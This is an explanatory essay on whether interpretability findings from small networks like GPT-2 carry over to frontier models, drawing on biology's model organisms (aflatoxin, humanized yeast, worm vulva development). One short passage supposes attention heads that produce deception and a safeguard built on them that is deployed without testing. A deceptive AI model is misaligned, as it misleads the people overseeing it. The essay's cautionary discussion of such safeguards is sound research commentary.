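# When mechanisms found in small neural networks tell us about frontier AI models

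## What is inferred when a small-model finding is applied to a frontier model?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. They have done most of their detailed work on small networks, but the largest safety questions concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The developers of most frontier models keep the internals private, so researchers extrapolate by establishing a causal claim in a system they can study, the source, and applying it to one they mostly cannot, the target. Whether this is sound depends first on what they carry over, which varies widely from paper to paper.

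### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds to its values. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the text, unlike the model's parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training.

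A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a "query", and for that token and each earlier one a "key" and a "value". The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies over. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Researchers credit MLPs with much of the recall of facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave out a rescaling step and write the work of a layer as a sum:

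h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention heads have added their outputs. The final activations equal the initial ones plus everything the heads and MLPs added. This makes transformers convenient to study, because each head's contribution is a separate term that a researcher can delete or swap while the rest of the network keeps running.

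A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something, such as a word or a topic. A popular explanation for why neurons respond this way is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

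A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers use it as a diagram of the mechanism, the parts and interactions that produce the behaviour.

### What removing a part can show

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and about 124 million parameters. It completes about 80% of such sentences correctly, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this skill with a circuit of 26 heads sorted into seven classes, including "name-mover" heads, which supply the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one.

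The evidence for a circuit like this comes from causal interventions, in which a researcher removes or replaces an internal activation to see whether the behaviour changes. To test one name-mover head, the researcher runs the model on the sentence and measures how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". The researcher then runs the model with the two names swapped and saves the head's output to the residual stream. Finally, the researcher runs the original sentence again, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If the preference shifts towards "John", the head contributes to the answer. Setting the head's output to zero is a cruder version of the same test.

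Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss almost this experiment in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A positive result supports the claim that changing this head changes the answer under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the head is the only mechanism, because another route through the network might do the same job, or that the result holds for every sentence of the kind. Networks can also compensate for a missing part, a "hydra effect" that Barez and colleagues count among the obstacles to reliable control. Wang and colleagues checked their own circuit, which covers one narrow skill in a very small model, for faithfulness, completeness and minimality (roughly, whether it reproduces the behaviour, leaves nothing out and contains nothing unnecessary). The checks supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

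A claim can be overstated before anyone applies it to a second model. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure is uncertain, because AI models did some of the annotating and the result depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Still, applying a slightly overstated finding about GPT-2 to a frontier model does not make it more accurate.

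### Why the studied models are small

The most obvious reason to study small models is that they need less computing power. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs per sentence, and testing every pair takes 10,296, which is easy with a model of that size. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined 36 small models at 16 points in their training, all on a 2022 Mac laptop. By contrast, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to store them at one byte each. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists computing demands as one of three obstacles to studying frontier models, along with superposition and the complexity of finding circuits.

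Access matters as much, because researchers cannot patch an attention head in a model they can use only through a chat window. On one capability index from 1 September 2026, reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were all closed and the next four had downloadable weights.

To learn whether a circuit is an accident of one training run, a researcher also has to train the model again from different random starting weights. This is easy with Pythia, a suite of models built for research, because its developers released nine such reruns at each of several sizes, with snapshots from throughout training. No comparable set of reruns exists for models near the frontier. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe needed for a faithful rerun.

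Researchers also study small models partly out of habit. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on language models' handling of syntax. Google's 2018 model BERT supplied 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2 and two close relatives of BERT together supplied 62%. The review covers only syntax research up to July 2025, so research on other topics may rely less on these models.

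An alternative to this inference is to study each important model directly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* leans toward this approach because frontier models differ in training data and design and so need individual analysis. Developers can already do some of this on their own systems, and automated tools for finding circuits reduce the work involved. Trott replies that even with many automatically mapped circuits, researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike. Direct study also requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers and most regulators don't have this access for closed models, so they will continue to rely on inference.

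### Three kinds of source

Small-model findings come from quite different systems, and the weak point of the inference differs with them.

A toy model is a very small network that researchers train on an artificial task, such as adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that they can work out its computation in full. Their understanding can be very complete, but the network was not trained on language, so applying a finding from it to a language model involves a change of task as well as size.

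In this report, a small language model has about ten million to a few billion parameters and is trained on ordinary text. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models are the usual examples. They are trained to predict the next token, as frontier models are in their first stage of training, so the main differences that could undermine the comparison are size, data and later training.

An AI model organism is a network of any size that researchers deliberately train to show a trait, such as a hidden preference, so that they can study it. They want to know how such a trait works when it arises in the target model without anyone intending it, but a trait trained in on purpose may work differently internally.

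### The distance to the target

In late 2026, the frontier includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the first two models named in a November test on *Our latest work*, the publications page of the AI research group Epoch AI. Outsiders can only estimate the size of such systems. Epoch AI gives a figure for the computation used to train Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, but labels the figure "speculative".

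Open models give a firmer idea of the scale. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 22,000 times as many as GPT-2 small has. The fairer comparison may be with the 104 billion parameters that Kimi K3 uses for any one token, which is still more than 800 times as many. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for Kimi K3's predecessor, about fifty times as many. The gap in training computation is wider still. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the 410-million-parameter Pythia took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train. xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025), the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶, took more than 100,000 times as many by that estimate.

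Frontier models can differ from small ones in training and architecture as well as in size. After learning to predict text, Kimi K2 was trained further on synthetic records of AI agents at work and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The basic GPT-2 and Pythia models had neither. Kimi K3 also departs from the textbook transformer. For each token it selects 16 of 896 specialised "expert" blocks, and its model card shows a newer form of attention in 69 of its 93 layers. A researcher looking for GPT-2's name-mover heads in Kimi K3 would first have to decide what counts as one.

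### Four claims that look alike

Someone who applies the GPT-2 finding to Fable 5.2 could be making any of four claims, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A transformer can learn to pick the right name by using heads that copy names. | One network that does so |
| Presence | Fable 5.2 has heads that copy names in this way. | Finding them in Fable 5.2, or a strong reason to expect them |
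| Main cause | Fable 5.2 gets these sentences right mainly because of those heads. | Interventions in Fable 5.2 that also rule out other routes |
| Control | Switching those heads off will stop Fable 5.2 from picking the right name. | Trying exactly that, on varied text |

Wang and colleagues made a good case for the existence claim, and the size of GPT-2 small hardly matters for that purpose, since one example is enough. Existence claims are useful because they give researchers a mechanism to look for and refute the view that no transformer could work that way. But they don't establish whether the target model uses that mechanism.

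The presence claim, that the frontier model contains the same mechanism, requires either inspecting that model or making a bridging assumption. The usual assumption is the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Even then, the claim must be worded carefully. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of a hypothetical paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" at numbered positions in layer 4 of a small Pythia model. If the same model were retrained from a new random start, there would be no reason to expect the heads at those positions to do the same job, so any finding that carries over must be more general than their positions.

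A mechanism can be present in the target model without being the main cause of the behaviour, if a larger network has found a better method and relies on that. As Barez and colleagues note, even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give researchers reliable control of the behaviour, and an intervention that steers one model may fail in another. A successful intervention also does not prove that the mechanism is the main cause, because pushing activations in some direction can reliably change behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction to produce it.

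A paper can prove the existence claim and end up cited for control without anyone being dishonest. Imagine a paper that reports "GPT-2 small picks names using name-mover heads". A second paper cites it for "language models have name-mover heads", which drops the name of the model. A third says that name-mover heads are how language models keep track of people, and a fourth proposes to fix a chatbot's confusion about names by editing its name-mover heads, still citing the GPT-2 paper. Real papers can make this shift easy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) cites the GPT-2 study among the evidence that large language models learn circuits, and its next sentence says that these discoveries "have enabled targeted interventions for alignment purposes". Naseem cites other work for the interventions and elsewhere lists the generalisation of circuits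 across models as a matter for future research, but a hurried reader could easily take the GPT-2 circuit as support for both claims.

Little is at stake when the finding concerns names in a sentence. If the same table included "heads that produce deception", the control claim would become the basis for a safeguard, which somebody may deploy without testing it in the model it is supposed to restrain.

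### Why biology is the comparison

Biologists have made similar inferences for more than a century. They delete a gene in yeast, worms or mice, observe the effect, and draw conclusions about people, on whom they cannot run the same experiment. The four claims all have counterparts in biology: that a gene can drive cell division, that people have the gene, that a fault in it is the main cause of some tumour, and that a drug against it will help the patient. Neuroscientists have the added difficulty, as Trott points out, that every brain is unique even within one species, but they still compare brains by their cell types, wiring and development. The parallel is clearly imperfect, because mice and people inherited much of their machinery from a common ancestor, whereas GPT-2 and Fable 5.2 did not. But researchers went on to test a great many animal findings in people and recorded the results,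 and interpretability mostly lacks such a record.

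## What justifies an inference from one species to another?

Biologists needed reasons to expect an animal finding to hold in people long before anyone counted how many such findings do. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel called this the problem of extrapolation. It arises because the source (the animal) and the target (people) almost certainly differ in ways that affect the causal relationship being studied.

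The easiest answer is simple induction, which assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel rejects this as a general rule. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott notes that the less researchers know about two species, the fewer differences they will be aware of, so ignorance makes extrapolation easier to justify. Simple induction also gives no reason to treat similarity as the default, and no guidance once somebody finds a difference.

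Simple induction can fail even between groups of people. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) cites the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on patients aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. The paper also points out that nobody applies simple induction consistently, since even its strongest defenders would not assume that a drug's effects in plants hold in humans. In practice, people extrapolate when they judge the two populations similar enough, and that judgement needs its own justification.

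### The extrapolator's circle

An obvious way to justify an inference from rats to people is to show that they share a mechanism, such as how they process a poison. But researchers can show this only by studying how people process the poison, which seems to make the rats unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle and credits it to critics of animal research. Two of those critics, the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, argued in the 1990s that by the time scientists know enough to trust an animal as a causal model of people, they already know most of what they hoped to learn from it.

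LaFollette and Shanks saw some use in animal experiments. They distinguished using animals to suggest hypotheses about people from using them to test those hypotheses, and objected mainly to the second. A later paper, *Evaluating animal models*, rejects their classification as flawed but credits it with highlighting a concern about extrapolation that persists today.

Treating every animal result as a mere hypothesis avoids the circle only if someone can then test the hypothesis in the target. Toxicologists, like outsiders studying a closed model, usually study a substitute because they can't run that test.

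*Models and mechanisms* states that a better account would need to explain how extrapolation can work even when source and target differ in causally relevant ways, and how researchers can establish that a source is suitable when they have only limited information about the target. Steel answers both demands with comparative process tracing.

### Comparative process tracing and the aflatoxin case

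Researchers using this method first work out the causal steps in the source, from the initial exposure to the final outcome. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. They choose those stages using what they know about related mechanisms in other species. For a suspected carcinogen, metabolism is an obvious stage to compare, because whether a compound causes cancer often depends on what the body turns it into.

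Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. Scientists had known for decades that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats. Population studies had also linked them to cancer in humans, but this was only a correlation, and a trial that fed aflatoxins to volunteers would be unethical. Experiments had not found that aflatoxins caused cancer in mice, so simple induction from rats and from mice gave opposite answers about humans.

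The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes convert it into another compound, and they do this in much the same way in mice, rats and people. The conversion is faster in mice, so a researcher who compared only this phase might have expected mice to be at greater risk than rats. In phase II, other enzymes make the compound harmless. Mice are extremely good at this, whereas rats and people are not.

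Researchers then traced what the surviving compound does. In the liver cells of living rats, it binds to DNA at sites containing guanine, one of the four DNA bases, and forms complexes called DNA adducts. These cells have unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair. The same mutations appear in human cells exposed to aflatoxin in a dish. They also appear in the activated cancer genes of exposed rats but not in those of unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model of people than the mouse, even though no one had observed the whole process in a human being.

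Steel also uses the adducts to judge the size of the effect. Human cells had substantially more of them than rat cells, which suggests that the cancer risk in rats is a lower bound for the risk in people. I would be careful with that step for the reason Trott gives. The human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in live animals, so the setting might explain the difference. The step also assumes that people are no better than rats at repairing damaged DNA or getting rid of damaged cells.

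### Why a late stage can stand in for earlier ones

Suppose that aflatoxin affects cancer risk only through DNA damage. The damage is D = f(x), where x is the exposure and f covers everything between exposure and damage, including both phases of metabolism. The risk is R = g(D), where g covers everything after the damage, so the overall effect is R = g(f(x)). A researcher who measures D in both species after the same exposure can compare their versions of f without knowing how either works. If D and g are the same in both species, the risk must be too, even if different chemistry produces the damage. If D differs, something between exposure and damage differs, but the measurement doesn't show what.

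Steel calls a stage like D a bottleneck. Parkkinen and Williamson, in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, require that once the state of the bottleneck is fixed, nothing upstream makes any further difference to what happens downstream. This condition fails if the cause has a second route to the outcome that bypasses the bottleneck.

Heart drugs provide an example from within a single species. Doctors believed that extra heartbeats after a heart attack raised the risk of sudden death, so they expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. A trial of 1,827 patients tested this, and the investigators stopped the drugs after ten months because too many people were dying. Of those who took encainide or flecainide, 4.5% had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. Howick and colleagues explain that the drugs had activated a mechanism that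 nobody suspected, and checking the extra heartbeats could not have revealed it.

Tests in monkeys failed to predict how the antibody TGN1412 would affect people. The antibody activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28, and the part of that receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in those monkeys as in people. Yet six volunteers became gravely ill from a runaway immune reaction after receiving one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no observed harm in the monkeys. One proposed explanation is that the human cells that drove the reaction carry CD28, while their counterparts in the monkeys don't. On this account, the two species shared the mechanism that researchers had compared, but people had another one that responded to the same drug. Parkkinen and Williamson call this problem masking, in which a further mechanism cancels, changes or overwhelms the effect of the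 one under study.

The aflatoxin comparison needed both the rat study and the human data. The rats supplied the link from DNA damage to tumours, and the human samples indicated whether people were likely to reach the same damage. Howick and colleagues conclude that comparative process tracing never escapes the circle, because the comparison needed human data on both phases of metabolism and, in their view, those data made the rat study redundant. This goes too far, since they also complain that the human evidence came from blood samples in a dish and did not include clinical outcomes. Such evidence cannot have replaced an experiment that followed animals to cancer.

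Their worry about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because Steel gives no general way to tell a real bottleneck from one that only looks complete. Parkkinen and Williamson reply that the worry is more serious for some claims than for others. A finding that a compound binds to its intended molecule carries over fairly easily because binding depends on few other parts of the body, whereas whether a drug helps a patient depends on a great many. Claims about the direction of an effect also hold across more differences between species than claims about its exact size or timing.

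Knowledge of mechanisms is often more useful for challenging an extrapolation than for justifying one. One important difference is enough to cast doubt on the inference, whereas supporting it requires ruling out every difference that matters. For example, the liver breaks down the drug benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected in advance that the drug could be dangerous for these patients.

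### Evidence from many species

Comparative process tracing is one of four strategies that Parkkinen and Williamson describe. The crudest of the others is enumerative induction, in which researchers collect the same result from many species and generalise to humans. It needs no knowledge of mechanisms, which makes it risky, because humans may respond differently even when many other species respond alike.

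Robustness analysis also uses many species, but it relies on the differences between them. Every other species is unlike humans in some way that could mislead researchers. If several species with unrelated peculiarities give the same result, those peculiarities probably don't explain it. For example, early experiments found that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, and later ones found the same in other species, although rats and dogs were less susceptible. Researchers did not yet understand the disease well enough to compare its mechanism across species, but the variety of animals made it unlikely that the damage was due to a quirk of rabbits.

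A species in which a result fails can be as informative as one in which it holds. In the 1970s, the biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues tested compactin, the first statin, which blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol. It had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and the company effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying the drug and found that rats' livers responded by producing more of the enzyme, which cancelled the drug's effect. This suggested that compactin would work in species without that response, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Explaining the failure in rats showed which result was the better guide to people, which a count of one failure and two successes would not have done. The compensation in rats resembles the hydra effect in neural networks.

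The remaining strategy is phylogenetic reasoning. When several related species share a trait, researchers infer that their common ancestor had it, and that the target, which descends from the same ancestor, probably has it too. This avoids the circle because they can learn about the target without examining the trait there. Yeast, for example, has two counterparts of the human gene for the enzyme that statins block. One group tested four statins on yeast strains that carried either a native gene or the human one, and learned how the drugs affect other processes in the cell. Yeast has no blood cholesterol or heart disease, so the experiment could not show that statins help patients. Phylogenetic reasoning works best for the parts of a mechanism, and it rarely rules out masking.

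### Specimens and constructions

Biologists use the word "model" for both fruit flies and equations, which can hide a difference in how the two support a conclusion. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, illustrate theoretical models with the work of the mathematician Vito Volterra. He wanted to explain why predatory fish had become relatively more common in the Adriatic after the First World War all but stopped fishing there. In modern notation, his equations are:

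dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. The constant a measures how readily predators catch prey, and b measures how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Over a full cycle, P averages r/a and V averages m/(ab). Fishing lowers r and raises m, so ending it leaves more predators and fewer prey, which matches the observation. Because Volterra had chosen every term, he knew which features his equations shared with the fishery, and his conclusion rested on that known analogy.

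The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students first collected fruit flies from places such as window sills, bred them, and took the results to show how heredity works in organisms as different as cats and plants. Nobody had designed the flies, and the researchers could not list beforehand the relevant similarities between them and other organisms. Levy and Currie argue that a model organism is a specimen of a wider class, and that researchers extrapolate from it empirically, usually on the basis of shared ancestry.

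Circumstantial evidence, as Levy and Currie call it, can also help. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how nerve cells fire, working mainly on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They suggested that the mechanism might be widespread because other experiments had shown sodium and potassium to have similar effects in tissue from frogs, crustaceans and mammalian hearts. This rough similarity across many species gave them grounds for extending their detailed finding beyond the squid.

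Another of Levy and Currie's examples involves a difference in size. Biologists had no live colossal squid to measure, so Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel measured the metabolism of smaller squid of the same family, over a range of sizes, and used a general model of metabolism to estimate the colossal squid's rate. The estimate was low enough to suggest that the colossal squid waits for its prey instead of chasing it. The inference needed both a trend across sizes and a reason to think that the colossal squid follows it, and common descent provided that reason.

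On this division, a toy neural network is more like Volterra's equations, because researchers choose its task and build it to be simple. GPT-2 small is closer to a specimen, but it lacks the shared ancestry that justifies treating a fly as a specimen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) raises the similar problem that, without a shared evolutionary history, it is unclear which systems neural networks represent when they stand in for animals.

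Shared ancestry alone does not justify an inference from one species to another. Rats are much more closely related to mice than to people, yet their response to aflatoxin is more like that of people. Levy and Currie accept that biologists are often unsure how widely a trait is shared across species, though they expect basic mechanisms to change less than others. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), hold that each claim about another species needs its own empirical justification. Researchers can also create some of the similarity they need, for example by putting human cells into mice with suppressed immune systems. These "humanised" mice allow a closer comparison with people, but the similarity in those cells does not come from common descent.

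### What an organism represents, and why researchers chose it

In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish an organism's representational target, the phenomenon it helps to explain, from its representational scope, the range of organisms to which the results should apply. ("Target" here means a phenomenon, not the system we draw a conclusion about.) If a study uses frogs to investigate breathing, the target is respiration and the scope might be all mammals. A claim can become broader in either respect. In the imagined chain of citations about name-mover heads, the step from GPT-2 small to "language models" widened the scope, and the step from picking a name to keeping track of people changed the target.

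The choice of organism also depends on its intended use, because a good example of vertebrates may be a poor substitute for a human. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* distinguishes animals that serve as examples of a large group, as zebrafish do for vertebrates, from those that substitute for a particular species, as rodents do for humans in medical research.

Researchers also choose organisms because they are easy to work with. In 1929 the physiologist August Krogh stated the principle that, for many problems, there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. Fruit flies, for example, are small and breed quickly, and their seasonal cycle suited the academic calendar. Choosing organisms this way is sensible, but it produces a biased sample. Critics such as the biologist Jessica Bolker have complained that species that do well in laboratories tend to lack complex life cycles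 and some of the ways other organisms adjust to their environment. Ankeny and Leonelli note that the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans* are both highly specialised, with genes that often differ considerably from their mammalian counterparts. Breeding for uniformity makes experiments easier to repeat but can make the animals even less representative.

Publication data give less support to some critics' further claim that a few favoured species are crowding out the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one analysis of 817,239 publications found that the share using model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. In the journal *Genetics*, however, the proportion of papers on non-model organisms has dropped sharply since 1960. By 2010 these papers were only a quarter of the articles but covered three quarters of the species diversity. A particular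 field can therefore rely on very few species even while the overall share of research on model organisms falls, much as research on syntax in language models has relied on BERT and GPT-2.

A finding can apply to other species even if the animal studied was chosen for convenience. Hodgkin and Huxley used the squid because its nerve fibre is so large that they could control the voltage across its membrane, not because squid are typical. Their case for a wider mechanism came from separate experiments on other animals. The size of the fibre alone gave them no reason to extend the result beyond squid.

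## Which biological mechanisms are shared, and which only look shared?

Phylogenetic reasoning works only if related species have kept the mechanism their common ancestor had. Some biologists have expected this to hold very widely. According to *The Saccharomyces Genome Database* (2026), a history of the main database of yeast genes, Jacques Monod and François Jacob repeated a well-known axiom that anything true of the bacterium *E. coli* must be true of elephants. Experiments support this expectation for some mechanisms and clearly refute it for others.

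### Human genes in yeast

Baker's yeast and humans last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago, yet about 30% of yeast genes have recognisable human counterparts, genes descended from the same ancestral gene. To test whether a counterpart can still do the same job, researchers delete the yeast gene, insert the human one and see whether the cell lives. *Efforts to make and apply humanized yeast* (Laurent, Young and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1987 experiment in which Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse took fission yeast that lacked *cdc2*, a gene it needs in order to divide. They added a large library of human genes and found one that allowed the cells to divide.

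In 2015 a group at the University of Texas at Austin ran this test on hundreds of genes. They chose yeast genes that are essential for growth and have exactly one human counterpart, so that no spare copy could hide the result. The human gene kept the yeast growing in 176 of 414 cases (43%), and including earlier published results raised the share to 47%. The method explains few of the failures, because 41 of 42 strains recovered when the group supplied the yeast's own gene in the same way.

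The pathway or complex a gene belonged to predicted success better than the similarity between the two proteins' sequences. Sequence similarity was useful when the proteins shared more than half or less than a fifth of their amino acids, but most pairs fell in between, where it predicted little. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* (Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues, 2022) explains that genes working together tended to succeed or fail together. In the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans, a related compound in yeast), 17 of 19 human genes worked, but none of the 13 tested genes from three large complexes did. Two of those complexes help to start DNA replication, and the third helps proteins to fold.

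The proteasome, a machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, suggests why. Human genes could replace 21 of the 28 yeast proteasome parts tested, and the seven failures formed two clusters of parts that touch each other. One of the seven, β2, worked after the researchers changed a single amino acid. It still worked when they also disabled its ability to cut proteins. Yeast can do without that ability as long as the proteasome assembles and its other cutters are intact, so the human part had failed because it did not fit its neighbours.

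A failed replacement is therefore weak evidence that two genes do different jobs. The amount of protein can also be wrong. Kachroo and colleagues give the example of *UROS*, a human gene for making heme, which poisons yeast when a foreign promoter controls it but works under the yeast's own control. (A promoter is the stretch of DNA that helps to determine where and how strongly a gene is active.)

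A successful replacement can also mislead, because a human enzyme can do the job of a yeast enzyme it isn't related to. Yeast with a faulty version of one sterol enzyme survived on human PMVK, which carries out the same reaction but descends from a different ancestral gene. Growth in a laboratory also tests only what yeast needs there, and nobody knows whether non-essential genes could be replaced as often as essential ones.

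### Families of genes, and genes with new jobs

Many human genes belong to families that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated, so one yeast gene may have several human counterparts. In *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence*, Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) tested whether human counterparts could replace 130 such yeast genes. At least one counterpart worked for 52 of them (40%), close to the rate for yeast genes with a single human counterpart. But only 74 of the 308 human genes (24%) worked, and all the counterparts worked for only 12 of those 52 yeast genes.

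Which member of a gene family works need not be random, though. When a family had two human members and only one worked, it was the one closer to the yeast gene in 86% of cases. The working member also tended to be active in more tissues. In larger families, the working members had kept more of the ancestral gene's interaction partners. Saying "humans have this yeast gene" is therefore incomplete when humans have several versions of it, because some may now have different functions.

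A whole group of genes can also take on a new role. Genes that affect how yeast responds to the drug lovastatin overlap with genes that mammals use to grow blood vessels, which yeast doesn't have. Researchers used this overlap to identify the antifungal drug thiabendazole as a promising way to disrupt blood vessels. The yeast work helped show how the genes interact, but nobody could have learned from yeast alone what those genes build in a mammal.

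### The same organ from different signals

The roundworms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* are an opposite case, in which the trait stayed the same while the mechanism changed. Their last common ancestor lived 250–420 million years ago. Both form a vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs, from the same three precursor cells, which take on the same pattern of roles. Someone who watched only the cells would probably conclude that the two worms use the same mechanism.

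*C. elegans* and *P. pacificus* use different signals to start forming the vulva. In *C. elegans*, a cell in the gonad releases a signal of the epidermal growth factor (EGF) family, and the vulval precursor cells relay it through the protein RAS. *P. pacificus* relies on another family of signals, WNT, which reach the precursor cells from both the gonad and the tail. *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk in Nematode Vulva Induction* (Wang and Sommer, 2011) reports that 99% of *P. pacificus* worms without *bar-1*, a gene that relays WNT signals, had no vulva.

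The contrast is not absolute, because *C. elegans* also needs WNT signals, first to keep the precursor cells ready and later to orient one of them. Biologists still debate whether WNT also helps start vulva formation in that species. In *P. pacificus*, deleting only one component would have understated WNT's role. Wang and Sommer report that the vulva formed normally in 83% of worms lacking one WNT signal and 93% of worms lacking one receptor, but in only 2% of worms lacking both.

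*Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) describes how losing the gene *lin-39* prevents the worms *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus* from forming a vulva, but in different ways. In *C. elegans* the precursor cells fuse with surrounding tissue, whereas in *P. pacificus* they die. A researcher who deleted the gene and recorded only whether a vulva was present would see the same result in both species and miss this difference.

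Developmental system drift, or system drift, is a change in the genetic basis of a trait that leaves the trait itself the same. Biologists use the term only for traits that the species being compared inherited from a common ancestor. For example, some *Heliconius* butterflies evolved matching wing colours separately, so differences in the genetics behind those colours are not drift.

Whether a mechanism counts as conserved can depend on how finely one describes it. Vertebrate embryos use a molecular clock, a set of genes that switch on and off in cycles, to form the segments that become the spine. McColgan and DiFrisco cite a comparison that found 40 to 100 of these genes per species in mice, chickens and zebrafish, but only the counterparts of *Hes1* and *Hes5* cycled in all three. Three signalling pathways, however, had the same roles in every species. Findings about the pathways would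 therefore have carried over from fish to mice, unlike most findings about particular cycling genes.

### How a mechanism can change while its result stays the same

Stabilising selection favours a particular value of a trait and removes individuals that are too far from it. The mechanism that produces the trait can still change, because selection acts on the trait's value, and genetic changes that don't affect that value can spread by chance.

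Suppose two proteins both switch on a gene, and the gene's activity is *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are their contributions. If selection holds the activity at 10, a population can evolve from *a* = 10 and *b* = 0, through *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, to *a* = 0 and *b* = 10. The second protein has then replaced the first without any change in the gene's activity.

Drift can also happen through compensation. Many genes affect more than one trait, so when selection favours a change in one trait, the genetic change behind it may disturb another. Selection then favours further mutations that repair the damage. McColgan and DiFrisco point out that this route requires the second trait to be sensitive to genetic change, since otherwise there would be no damage to repair. The first route instead requires a trait that tolerates changes in the genes behind it.

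*System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans, 2026) simulated the first kind of drift in the gene networks that control stem cells at the tip of a plant shoot. Each simulated plant had 14 types of gene, and its chance of reproducing depended on where two of them were active. Twenty populations of 1,000 plants evolved for 50,000 generations, and 15 of them reached a good pattern. Most regulatory links between genes lasted a few hundred to a few thousand generations, much as they did in a control run without selection. A few links lasted more than 5,000 generations. These had appeared as the plants became fitter, which suggests that the plants depended on them.

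The team then made five copies of each of the eight best populations and let them evolve separately for another 50,000 generations. They left two of the eight out of the analysis because their fitness was still rising. Evolution gradually replaced even the long-lived links. In one population, gene 0 switched on gene 8, and for the first 60,000 generations removing that link badly damaged fitness. In one of the copies, gene 5 then began to switch on gene 8 too, and the old link became unnecessary and eventually disappeared. By generation 100,000, two of the five copies still used gene 0 to switch on gene 8, two used gene 1 and one used gene 5.

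At generation 50,000, this population had an essential link with a long history. A biologist who predicted that the link would remain essential in all five of the population's descendants would have been wrong about three of them. Other links survived in all five, so the drift was uneven.

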